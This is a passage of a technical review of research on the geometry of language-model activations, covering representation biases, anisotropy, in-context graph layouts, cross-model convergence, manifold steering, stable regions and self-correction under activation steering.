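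Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one. The network used both features in the same way at that point, since a final linear step turned each into an answer. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

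Part of the gap came from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard one first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest was related to the number of ways to compute a feature. A network can check whether exactly one of two entries is a one by computing "either, but not both", or by computing "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These routes leave different intermediate results, which spread the activity over more dimensions. Once they counted every pattern of the relevant entries and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

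Features present in 10% of the training examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. In transformers that gave several answers in a row, features reported earlier generally explained more variance just before the output.

These biases were common but not universal. Networks trained with the Adam algorithm and a moderate amount of dropout (randomly switching off units during training) ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In an image task, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour first and more easily. The structure that training produces therefore depends on the combination of architecture, algorithm and task.

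Variance was a poor guide to importance. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer for the hard feature by shifting the activations less than they had to for the easy one. A plot of the first two principal components would also mislead, because an activation rebuilt from only those two components gave perfect answers for the easy feature but chance-level answers for the hard one.

The bias did affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the trained networks' activations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy one. This directly supports the structured view, although only in small networks, because the geometry from one round of training influenced which of two equally good solutions the next round found.

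### Why activations lean in a few directions

Activations for unrelated texts often point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Some anisotropy is present before training, as in untrained GPT-2. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews other explanations, including the influence of rare tokens on training and the use of the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens. It also proposes one based on how often tokens occur.

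They followed each token's starting vector through the later stages of training and measured how far it moved from its average position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, two families of models that predict the next token, common tokens moved less than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between frequency and distance. In EuroBERT, which learns to fill in masked words in several languages, the correlation was weaker, at −0.2 for one model size and 0.1 for another.

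Bernas and colleagues assume that activations lie near curved surfaces. A short stretch of any curve is almost straight. On a circle of radius 1, the straight line between two points is 4% shorter than the arc when the arc has length 1, but only 0.04% shorter when the arc has length 0.1. If common tokens stay close to their average positions, the activations used in training lie mostly on short stretches, where the bends are barely detectable. Training should then strengthen the tangent directions, which run along the surface, more than the directions that lead away from it.

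To test this, Bernas and colleagues estimated tangent directions from activations during training and compared them with the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. Gradients were unusually large along the tangent directions. These directions also accounted for much more of the gradients' anisotropy than an equal number of directions leading away from the surface. This is good evidence that training pushes hardest along the tangent directions. The role of token frequency is less certain, because they treat a vector's movement during training as if it were variation between contexts, and because the frequency effect nearly vanished in EuroBERT.

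### What a prompt can rearrange

The arrangement of a trained model's activations can change. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), a different group from the one that studied polytopes, placed common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid. They generated a long sequence by stepping from each word to a neighbouring one, then gave it to Llama 3.1 8B as a prompt without describing the grid.

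Given a long enough sequence, the model's activations took on the grid's layout. Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the first two principal components at layer 26, where the words appeared in roughly their grid positions. The same happened with words arranged in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the prompt had put them.

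To measure the change, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours on the graph and 0 if they are not. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the prompt grew longer, and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word. Simply remembering which words had followed each other would have produced a different learning curve. Identical activations for all the words would also give zero energy, but the plots and a version of the test with standardised activations rule that out.

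A ring of words has the same symmetry as the months of the year. Park and colleagues prove that if activations minimise the energy without collapsing, their first two principal components must show the graph.

This is the best evidence that latent space remains malleable after training, but there are limits. Park and colleagues tested words that already had a strong arrangement by putting the seven weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order. The calendar ring stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the scrambled order. The calendar ring therefore kept the directions with the most variance but did not control the predictions, which is consistent with Lampinen and colleagues' finding that variance is a poor measure of importance.

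The way the activations rearrange may be a fixed tendency of the model. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) derives the rearrangement from a built-in bias of language models towards layouts that change little between neighbours in the graph supplied by the prompt.

A model may form the new arrangement and still struggle to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues reproduced the rearrangement in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. The models continued a sequence well when they could do so immediately. They performed worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to begin a separate reply, although their activations matched the graph just as well.

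Lepori and colleagues also followed the sequence with examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down the grid", and asked the models to apply it to a new word. On a grid of sixteen words, accuracy was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not too difficult for them. The researchers call the learned arrangement largely inert, meaning it is present in the activations but has little influence on later tasks.

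It does seem to influence the original task. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed sequences from two graphs in one prompt and found both layouts in the activations at once, in orthogonal directions. Copying late-layer activations from a run on one graph almost completely transferred the preference for that graph's transitions. They conclude that the model both infers the graph and copies recent transitions. The evidence so far suggests that a prompt can quickly change how activations are arranged and how the model continues the same pattern, but is less effective at giving the model a map it can use for something else.

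### Whether different models converge

If shapes come largely from data, models trained on similar data should develop similar shapes. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a stronger claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world as they become more capable, even if one processes text and another images. As evidence, they reported that the measured similarity between models' representations rose with capability. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

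*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that the usual measures of agreement between networks rise with network size even without real agreement. One cause is reporting only the best-matching pair of layers, which favours large models because they have more pairs to compare. Two 12-layer models give 144 scores, while two 48-layer models give 2,304, and the highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

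Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that they compared one item's activation in the first model with an unrelated item's activation in the second. They counted a real score only to the extent that it exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still matched in which items were near each other, but not in the distances between them, even for near neighbours. For example, two models might both place Sweden and Denmark closest to Norway, but at different distances.

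The correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that applying the correction to a maximum over layers can cause the loss of overall agreement, so they consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since some use only which items are neighbours and others use distances.

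Even genuine agreement between models doesn't necessarily mean that they have learned the same underlying reality. Karkada and colleagues' results suggest that models share a circle of months because their training texts share the same word counts. Similarity scores can also exaggerate how much two networks have in common. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on hard features sometimes looked more similar to networks that computed only easy features than to other networks trained on the same hard task. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) proposes analysing what representations do in tasks, because a match between activations may be a spurious correlation.

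Shared neighbourhoods are the best-supported form of convergence. They matter for the structured view because Yao and colleagues had objected that a geometry describes only one training run until someone shows that it recurs in others. Neighbourhoods do recur across many models, but researchers have not settled whether exact distances and overall shape do.

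## How a network responds when its activations are moved

Circles and curves show that activations don't fill a latent space evenly, but equal displacements could still have equal effects on the network's output. To test whether they do, researchers replace an activation partway through a run with one they have chosen, let the later layers continue from there, and record how the output changes.

### Two routes from Monday to Thursday

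If the activations for the seven days of the week lie at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4° apart, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154.3°. Adding more and more of a steering vector moves an activation from Monday to Thursday in a straight line through the inside of the circle. The activation could also travel along the arc, past Tuesday and Wednesday.

Both midpoints lie in the same direction from the centre, at 77.1°, exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday. But the straight line's midpoint is only cos 77.1° = 0.22 from the centre. Its direction differs from Tuesday's by 25.7°, so its distance from Tuesday is

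$$\sqrt{1 + 0.22^2 - 2 \times 0.22 \times \cos 25.7^\circ} = 0.81.$$

The arc's midpoint is $2\sin(25.7^\circ/2) = 0.45$ from Tuesday. The same method gives the other distances:

| Day | Distance from the straight line's midpoint | Distance from the arc's midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, Wednesday | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Monday, Thursday | 0.97 | 1.25 |
| Sunday, Friday | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| Saturday | 1.22 | 2.00 |

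Halfway along the straight line, the activation is not much closer to Tuesday than to Saturday. Suppose the network scores each day by taking the dot product of the activation and that day's position, multiplies the scores by 5 (an invented factor), and converts them into probabilities with softmax. At the arc's midpoint, Tuesday and Wednesday get 48% each. At the straight line's midpoint, they get 29% each, Monday and Thursday get 14% each, and the other three days share the remaining 14%.

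Equal steps along the straight line also have unequal effects. Moving along the first quarter of the line turns the activation by 12° around the circle, and moving along the second quarter turns it by 65°. The activation is nearest to Tuesday or Wednesday for 29% of the straight line, compared with 67% of the arc. The output can therefore seem to jump from Monday to Thursday even though the activation moves at a constant speed.

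This doesn't prove that straight lines are a bad way to steer. A real network's response depends on its later layers, so we need an experiment to measure it. If the network first rescaled every activation to length 1, for example, the two midpoints would give identical outputs, because they lie in the same direction.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tried both routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, and changed the activation at the question's last token in layer 28 of 32. For the curved route, they used their cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. It lies within the first 64 principal components and passes exactly through each answer's average activation. They drew a second curve in the same way through the averaged output probabilities.

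Distances along the activation curve agreed closely with distances along the output curve. For the months of the year, the correlation was 0.89, but it fell to 0.53 when the researchers used straight-line distances between activations instead.

For each pair of answers, they then took 50 points along each route, inserted them one at a time into runs on 16 randomly chosen prompts, and averaged the outputs. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, a behaviour they call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any of the possible answers.

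To put a number on this, they measured how far each steered output was from the nearest point on the output curve, and added up the results. They call the total the cumulative energy:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50} \min_{q}\left(-\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i^{(k)}\, q_i}\right).$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the list of output probabilities at point $k$ of the route, and $q$ can be any list on the output curve. The inner sum is 1 when the two lists are identical and shrinks as they overlap less. A low energy means the steered outputs resemble the model's unsteered outputs.

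| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight | Energy, along the curve | Energy, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight route had 2.8 times the energy of the curved one on average. The absolute energies matter too. Suppose a steered output puts 30% of its probability on tokens that aren't weekdays, and otherwise matches a natural output that puts almost nothing there. The inner sum is then $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$, which adds 0.18 to the energy. Five such points out of fifty would account for nearly all of the straight weekday route's energy of 0.93, so most of that route may be harmless. For ages, the average point on the straight route adds 0.27, more than the 0.18 in the example.

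The method also worked on a surface. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama long random walks over a five-by-five grid of words, which make its activations take on the grid's layout. They fitted a sheet to the activations and moved along one of its two coordinates. This changed the predicted word's row but not its column, or the reverse. Straight-line steering again jumped between the two ends. Lepori and colleagues had found that models could make little use of arrangements like this in a new task, but moving an activation across the sheet changes the predictions in the original task.

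### How much of this is built in

The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers joined the averages in alphabetical or numerical order. If the activations for different ages were unrelated random vectors, any two would be about equally far apart. Each one-year step along the curve would then have about the same length, and distance along the curve would be proportional to the difference in age. If the steps along the output curve were also roughly equal, the correlation would be close to 1 without any real geometry. The correlations for weekdays and months are better evidence, because their order came from the activations' own positions in the first two principal components.

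The steering result also follows partly from how the route was constructed. The curved route passes exactly through the average activation for Tuesday, so the model can be expected to answer "Tuesday" there. A fairer comparison would be a chain of straight segments from one day's average to the next, which uses the same labels but no curvature. On the circle in the example, the midpoint of the segment between Tuesday and Wednesday is 0.43 from both days, slightly closer than the midpoint of the arc. The curved route's advantage in this example therefore comes entirely from passing through the days in order.

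In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) object that the method needs labelled averages and that someone must decide beforehand whether these form a loop or an open curve. They replaced both with a small network trained to place activations far apart when their outputs differ, and steered along the shortest paths in that network's space. They still had to list the possible answers, such as the seven day names. On the same four tasks, their paths had lower energy than both of Wurgaft and colleagues' routes for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The curve through the averages is therefore not always the most natural route, even by Wurgaft and colleagues' own measure. Oozeer and colleagues do not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since their data are a finite set of clusters.

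The measure is open to dispute. By this measure, an output is natural if it lies near a curve that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through average outputs, but the parts of the curve between two days are interpolated. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences balanced between two days, the activations instead moved towards the centre of the circle, where the straight route goes.

Both routes also end at the average activation for the target answer. Someone who only wants the model to output "Thursday" doesn't need it to output "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way. The curve helps when the goal is an intermediate value, as when someone wants to raise an age by ten years rather than sixty.

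The comparison also has a confound. Along the curve, the researchers changed only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. On the straight route, they replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, which also deleted any other information the activation held about that prompt. This deletion may have caused some of the strange outputs on the straight route.

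Finally, the tasks are simple. The possible answers are known and have an obvious order, and the answer is the next thing the model has to produce. Wurgaft and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether concepts such as refusal or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) have a geometry that researchers could recover from outputs this way.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took 20 evenly spaced points along the output curve, for instance from August to December, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search started from the straight line and made no use of the activation curve. They then measured how close the resulting path came to that curve:

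$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - c(x_t)\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

where $x_t$ is a point on the path, $c(x_t)$ is the nearest point on the activation curve, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of the path. A path that lies on the curve scores 1. On the seven-day circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would score about 0.2.

| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
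|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This largely answers the objection that the curve passes through the intermediate answers by design. The search had to produce the outputs for September, October and November in turn, but it could use any activations that did so, and the ones it found lay near those that real questions about these months produce. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of the work for general readers, rightly points out that the two geometries "need not align at all". A network could answer "October" for many activations that no question ever produces.

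Some unnatural activations probably do produce natural outputs. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to keep the search away from activations of unusual length, which they describe as a shortcut. They also confined the search to the first 32 principal components of activations from the same task. Natural outputs lead back to roughly natural activations when the search is restricted in these ways, but for ages the match is only partial, with an $R^2$ of 0.47.

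The reverse test doesn't help with the other objections. It measures naturalness against the same output curve, doesn't test whether anyone needs the intermediate answers, and covers the same simple tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test on their simulated car, where the path from the search was on average 0.29 from the activation curve and the straight line was 2.22 away. This result adds little, because the "output" was a list of probabilities for the car's position, computed from the activation's distance to points on the activation curve, so outputs and activations were bound to match. The blurred frames from the straight line are better evidence, because the network's own decoder generated them.

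### Curved beliefs about a distribution

Weekdays are separate items, so any curve through them has to cross gaps. A continuous quantity has no such gaps. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution they came from. The researchers use "the model's belief about the distribution" to mean only the prediction that its activations encode.

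When the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Varying the standard deviation from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500 gave a second curve. Similar shapes appeared in other Llama models and in two other model families. A probe trained to distinguish means of 300 and 350 became less accurate further along the curve, so no single direction represents the mean over the whole range.

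Sarfati and colleagues then steered activations from a mean of 300 towards 700, aiming to change only the mean. Straight-line steering moved the prediction to 500 but also made the bell curve much wider. Steering along the fitted curve moved the mean and kept the width close to 100.

Steering along a straight line need not produce the extra width. The steering was done at the last layer, where only a normalisation step and the final map to scores remain. If the two predictions were exact normal distributions and steering averaged their scores, the halfway point would be the desired normal distribution, with mean 500 and standard deviation 100. Averaging the probabilities instead would give a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100^2 + 200^2} = 224$. The widening must come from the normalisation step or from predictions that are only approximately normal. It is a property of this model that can't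 be deduced from the shape of the curve alone.

Wide predictions can also occur naturally. In another experiment, the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 halfway through the list. The model's predicted mean adjusted quickly, but its predicted distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. When the evidence changes, the model's own activations leave the curve for a standard deviation of 100 and pass through a state of high uncertainty, as they do under straight-line steering. Which route counts as natural depends on whether the goal is to imitate a model that has only been given numbers around 500 or one that is changing its estimate.

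### Regions where small moves change nothing

The experiments so far compared routes. A simpler test of equal displacements is to move along a single straight line and record how fast the output changes. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this with models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. They took the activations $A$ and $B$ that two prompts produce after the first layer, and replaced the first prompt's activation with mixtures of the two. For each mixture they measured

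$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\rVert,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and $F$ stands for all the later layers up to the last residual stream vector.

For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word, $d$ stayed nearly flat, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed nearly flat again. It would have risen in a straight line if equal displacements had equal effects. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Moving the activation within one barely changes the output, but moving it the same distance across the boundary changes it a great deal.

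For example, in a hypothetical network whose output changes as $1/(1 + e^{-20(\alpha - 0.5)})$, the first 30% of the line produces less than 2% of the total change, and the fifth of the line between $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$ produces 76%.

For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to steady. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. This is plausible, but they divided each curve by its own final value, so a steady rise shows how the change is spread along the line, not whether it is small.

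The sharp jumps come from training. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, and the jumps became sharper during training. Larger models also had sharper jumps. GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models gave similar results, but Gemma did not. In a preliminary test after the seventh layer, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

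The regions are far larger than the areas in which every unit stays on the same side of zero. In the smallest Qwen2 model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone changed sign along lines that appeared to cross only one boundary between regions, so the jumps do not seem to come from individual units switching on or off.

This is the clearest evidence in the section against equal displacements, because it doesn't depend on labels or a fitted curve. It also explains why steering strength is hard to set. A vector may have almost no effect below some strength, but slightly above it the model may switch to a different continuation.

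### Self-correction under steering

The change a steering vector makes to a model's output may not last. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and added a direction associated with body positions to its activations at every token. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. Then, with the steering still on, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability that included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

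The experiment used 38 prompts and took its steering directions from sparse autoencoders. The strength of each direction was set so that a first attempt scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, then scored each attempt. The main measure is the share of all responses in which the model started again and its last attempt scored higher than its first.

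| Model | Started again | Started again and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2% or less | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.2% or less | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.2% or less | below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.2% or less | below 1% |

None of the 7,892 responses generated without steering started again, so steering causes the behaviour. The largest model shows this behaviour most, but McKenzie and colleagues note that the models also differ in architecture and training, so size may not be the reason. The measure does not count cases where a model gradually returns to the subject without explicitly marking the change.

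To look for a cause inside the model, the researchers compared responses paired with their own prompts to responses paired with the wrong ones. They found 26 entries in the autoencoder's dictionary whose activity differed between the two. When they set these entries to zero during steering, the share of responses that started again fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, and the share that also improved fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing randomly chosen entries of similar activity had no such effect (4.2% improved). On 20 new prompts, removing the 26 entries cut successful corrections by 30% to 45%.

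These entries contribute to self-correction, but most of it remains without them. They also don't obviously detect when the subject has drifted, since about half were more active on mismatched text and the other half on matched text.

The off-topic text, rather than the disturbed activations, seems to trigger the restarts. McKenzie and colleagues began an unsteered model's response with off-topic text and let the model continue. The text was enough to make it restart in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In the matching test, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded.

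They argue that something else helps the model to stay on the subject afterwards. In 447 episodes of self-correction, they scored what the steered model wrote under three conditions:

| Condition | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered, with no preceding text | 8.7 |
| Steered, after relevant text of the same length as the correction | 30.4 |
| Steered, the model's own text after it had corrected itself | 54.5 |

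Preceding relevant text explains about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism. However, some of the gap between the middle and last rows would appear even if the correction itself had no lasting effect, because an episode counts as self-correction only if the later attempt scored better than the first. The last row therefore contains only responses that had already turned out well, while the middle row had no such selection.

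When McKenzie and colleagues added an instruction to return to the subject after any drift, the share of restarts in Llama 3.3 70B rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts succeeded no more often than before.

### Why recovery is not proof of an attractor

A model that returns to its subject may seem like a ball rolling back into a valley. The bottom of such a valley is called an attractor. In a system that changes step by step under a fixed rule, an attractor is a state or set of states that the system never leaves once it arrives, and that it moves towards from every state close enough. The starting states that lead there form the attractor's basin of attraction.

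In the weekday loop, the rule that moves the state a tenth of the way back to Monday at every step makes Monday an attractor. After ten steps, 35% of any displacement is left, and after fifty, only 0.5%. If steering also pushes the state 5° away from Monday at every step, the state settles where the push and the return cancel out, 50° from Monday and almost at Tuesday. A system with an attractor can therefore recover only partly while the steering stays on, much as the explanation of probability kept its reference to Snell's law.

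But partial recovery also has a simpler explanation. A language model computes every new token from the whole text so far, which still includes the original question. The restart adds more words that point back to that question. The model can therefore return to the subject even if nothing in its latent space pulls displaced activations back. McKenzie and colleagues' test with unsteered models supports this explanation, since the off-topic text alone caused restarts. The low rate of recovery also fits poorly with an attractor. If the steered activations had been inside a basin, nearly all of the responses should have returned to the subject, although some may have done so without an explicit remark.

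Sarfati and colleagues use the term "attractors" for the two states in their switching experiment, one for numbers around 300 and one for numbers around 700. The activations move to the second state because the prompt keeps supplying numbers around 700. An attractor in the strict sense would draw displaced activations back without new evidence from the prompt.

One informal study mapped the activations of 207 prompts at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B to look directly for attractors. The activations formed about five clusters, including one for simple facts ("The capital of France is") and one for descriptions of scenes. To find gaps between clusters, the study linked each activation to its eight nearest neighbours and compared the shortest path through these links with the straight-line distance. Between clusters, the path was 2.7 to 3 times as long as the straight line, but within a cluster the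 two lengths were equal.

These ratios are weak evidence of gaps. A ratio of exactly 1 means only that the two activations are linked directly. A ratio near 3 could arise even in a featureless cloud of random points. In thousands of dimensions, such points are all about equally far apart, so a path with three links is about three times as long as the direct line. The mapping would need a random cloud for comparison.

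The steering results are more informative. As activations moved from one cluster to another in eleven steps, the generated text typically stayed identical for several steps, changed abruptly, and then stayed identical again. In one case, the prompt asked for a story about a lighthouse keeper, and the second activation came from the sentence about France. Partway through the steps, the keeper was named Paris. This pattern resembles what stable regions would produce, but it may exaggerate how sharp their boundaries are. If the model always writes its most probable token, the probabilities can shift gradually without changing the text until another token becomes the most probable.

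The mapping then placed activations at these points of change and tracked them while the model generated 40 tokens. Their distances from all the cluster centres stayed level or grew, and they moved closer in only about 51% of steps, roughly what chance would give. Activations that started well inside a cluster behaved the same way. In an attractor's basin, the activations should have moved closer to the centre of a cluster.

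This shows that sharp boundaries can exist without any sign of a pull on either side, but it doesn't rule out attractors in Gemma 3. Activations change from token to token anyway, because each token is a different word, and this could hide a weak return toward an attractor. A better test would run the model twice on the same fixed text, displace the activation once in one run, and measure whether the activations in the two runs get closer again.

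## Whether a geometry can contain a tendency

The clusters in Gemma 3 27B had sharp boundaries, but nothing seemed to pull activations towards their centres. A latent space can therefore have a pronounced shape without an obvious tendency. People who take the structured view often infer from a space's shape that it has built-in processing biases. These are different claims, because the shape is where activations lie and a bias is part of how the network processes them.

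### From shape to tendency

A disposition is what a thing would do under given conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The film-review network is disposed to recommend any film whose review produces an activation with $x$ above 2, even if no such review ever arrives. A tendency is a disposition that favours some outcomes over others.

The argument that a geometry can contain a tendency has four steps:

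1. A trained network's activations form a shape.
2. The network's output depends on where in that shape an activation lies.
3. The shape therefore influences the network's processing.
4. The tendency to process inputs in a certain way is therefore in the shape.

The evidence for step 1 is good, since Llama's weekday activations would rarely fall in calendar order by chance. Step 2 is true only of some directions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer in their small network must be irrelevant to its behaviour, because the network gives two yes-or-no answers.

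The mistake in step 3 is to confuse an activation's position with the shape that many activations form. During a single run, a transformer's later layers receive activations only for the tokens in one text, so the overall shape can't affect what they compute. The shape can affect training, because training fits the later layers to many activations at once. That is how the easy feature in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments came to dominate new classifiers.

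Even if the shape does influence processing, step 4 doesn't follow. The shape of a key influences whether a door opens, but so does the lock. To find out whether a tendency is in the shape, one can look for systems that have one without the other.

### The same behaviour without a readable shape

Lampinen and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of the first kind. Normally, you have to decrypt data before you can calculate with it. Homomorphic encryption allows the calculation to run on the encrypted data. Whoever holds the secret key then decrypts the result to get the answer that the plain data would have given.

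In 2010, van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published an encryption scheme simple enough to try by hand with small numbers. In this example, the secret key is 101, and the number to encrypt is 1 for a favourable film review or 0 for an unfavourable one. We encrypt it by adding a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. We decrypt the result by dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0).

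| Verdict | Encrypted number | Remainder after dividing by 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable (1) | 407 | 3 |
| Unfavourable (0) | 509 | 4 |
| Favourable (1) | 712 | 5 |
| Unfavourable (0) | 1,218 | 6 |

Adding the last two encrypted numbers gives 1,930, which has remainder 11. That is odd, so the sum decrypts to 1, meaning exactly one of the two reviews is favourable. Multiplying them gives 867,216, which has remainder 30 and decrypts to 0, meaning they aren't both favourable. These two operations, along with a constant 1, are enough to build any calculation on zeros and ones. The remainders grow with each step and must stay below the key, so real schemes use enormous numbers and include a way to shrink the remainders.

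A linear probe could not read the verdicts from this table, because favourable and unfavourable reviews alternate when the numbers are sorted by size. Checking for odd and even numbers doesn't separate them either, since each verdict has one of each. A key as small as 101 is easy to guess, but with a large enough key there is no known practical way to recover the verdicts without it. Once someone decrypted its output, a system that worked like this would give the same answer as the plain system for every review. It would therefore have all the same dispositions, even though its internal states would show no clusters, curves or directions, so a tendency doesn't require a readable shape.

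The remainders of the encrypted numbers could be called a structure, and Lampinen and colleagues grant that the right decoding scheme, a highly non-linear one, would recover the content. But if that counts as a shape, every system that computes reliably has one, and the structured view would no longer be a claim about distances or curves. The remainders also depend on the key. With 103 as the key instead of 101, the same four numbers decrypt to 0, 1, 0 and 1, which reverses every verdict.

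A better reply is that trained networks don't encrypt their activations. Lampinen and colleagues present the case as a thought experiment and did not train such a network. They note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar constraints may push networks towards simpler formats. The example therefore refutes the claim that a tendency must show up as a shape, but it isn't evidence that tendencies in real networks are usually hidden.

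### A clear shape that nothing reads

For the opposite case, suppose each activation in the film-review network has two extra numbers that place it on a circle according to the weekday on which the review appeared, while the final rule remains $x - 2$. A probe can read the day without error, but no verdict depends on the day, so the pullback distance between any two points on the circle is zero.

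GPT-2's weekday circle may be a partial example in a real network, since the model did about as well as chance on weekday questions. Later layers may still use the circle for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next.

A shape that no later layer uses can still matter if training continues. Suppose someone fine-tunes the film-review network to name the weekday a review appeared. A linear final layer could learn this from a few examples, because the circle already encodes the day. Without the circle, the earlier layers would also have to learn to compute the day. The circle gives the original network no tendency to name weekdays, but it makes that behaviour easier to train.

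### Points, weights or the pair

A small calculation shows where a default comes from. The $x$-values of the four film reviews are 3, 5, 1 and 1. The table gives the number of recommendations after shifting the activations, changing the final rule, or doing both.

| | Final rule x − 2 | Final rule x − 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Activations shifted by 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

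The original activations yield two recommendations or one, depending on the rule, so the activations alone don't determine the default. The rule $x - 2$ yields two recommendations or four, depending on the activations, so the final weights alone don't determine it either. The default depends on the activations and the final weights together. Shifting both by the same amount restores the original result, as the re-coordination argument would predict.

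The neutral view places all of a network's tendencies in its weights. This doesn't help anyone decide what to change at a particular layer, because the weights determine everything the network does with a given input, including the activations that the earlier layers produce. "The latent space has a bias" is acceptable shorthand if it means that the activations at that layer, together with the later layers that use them, favour some outputs.

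### Three meanings of "bias"

"Processing bias" is a confusing phrase because researchers use "bias" for at least three things.

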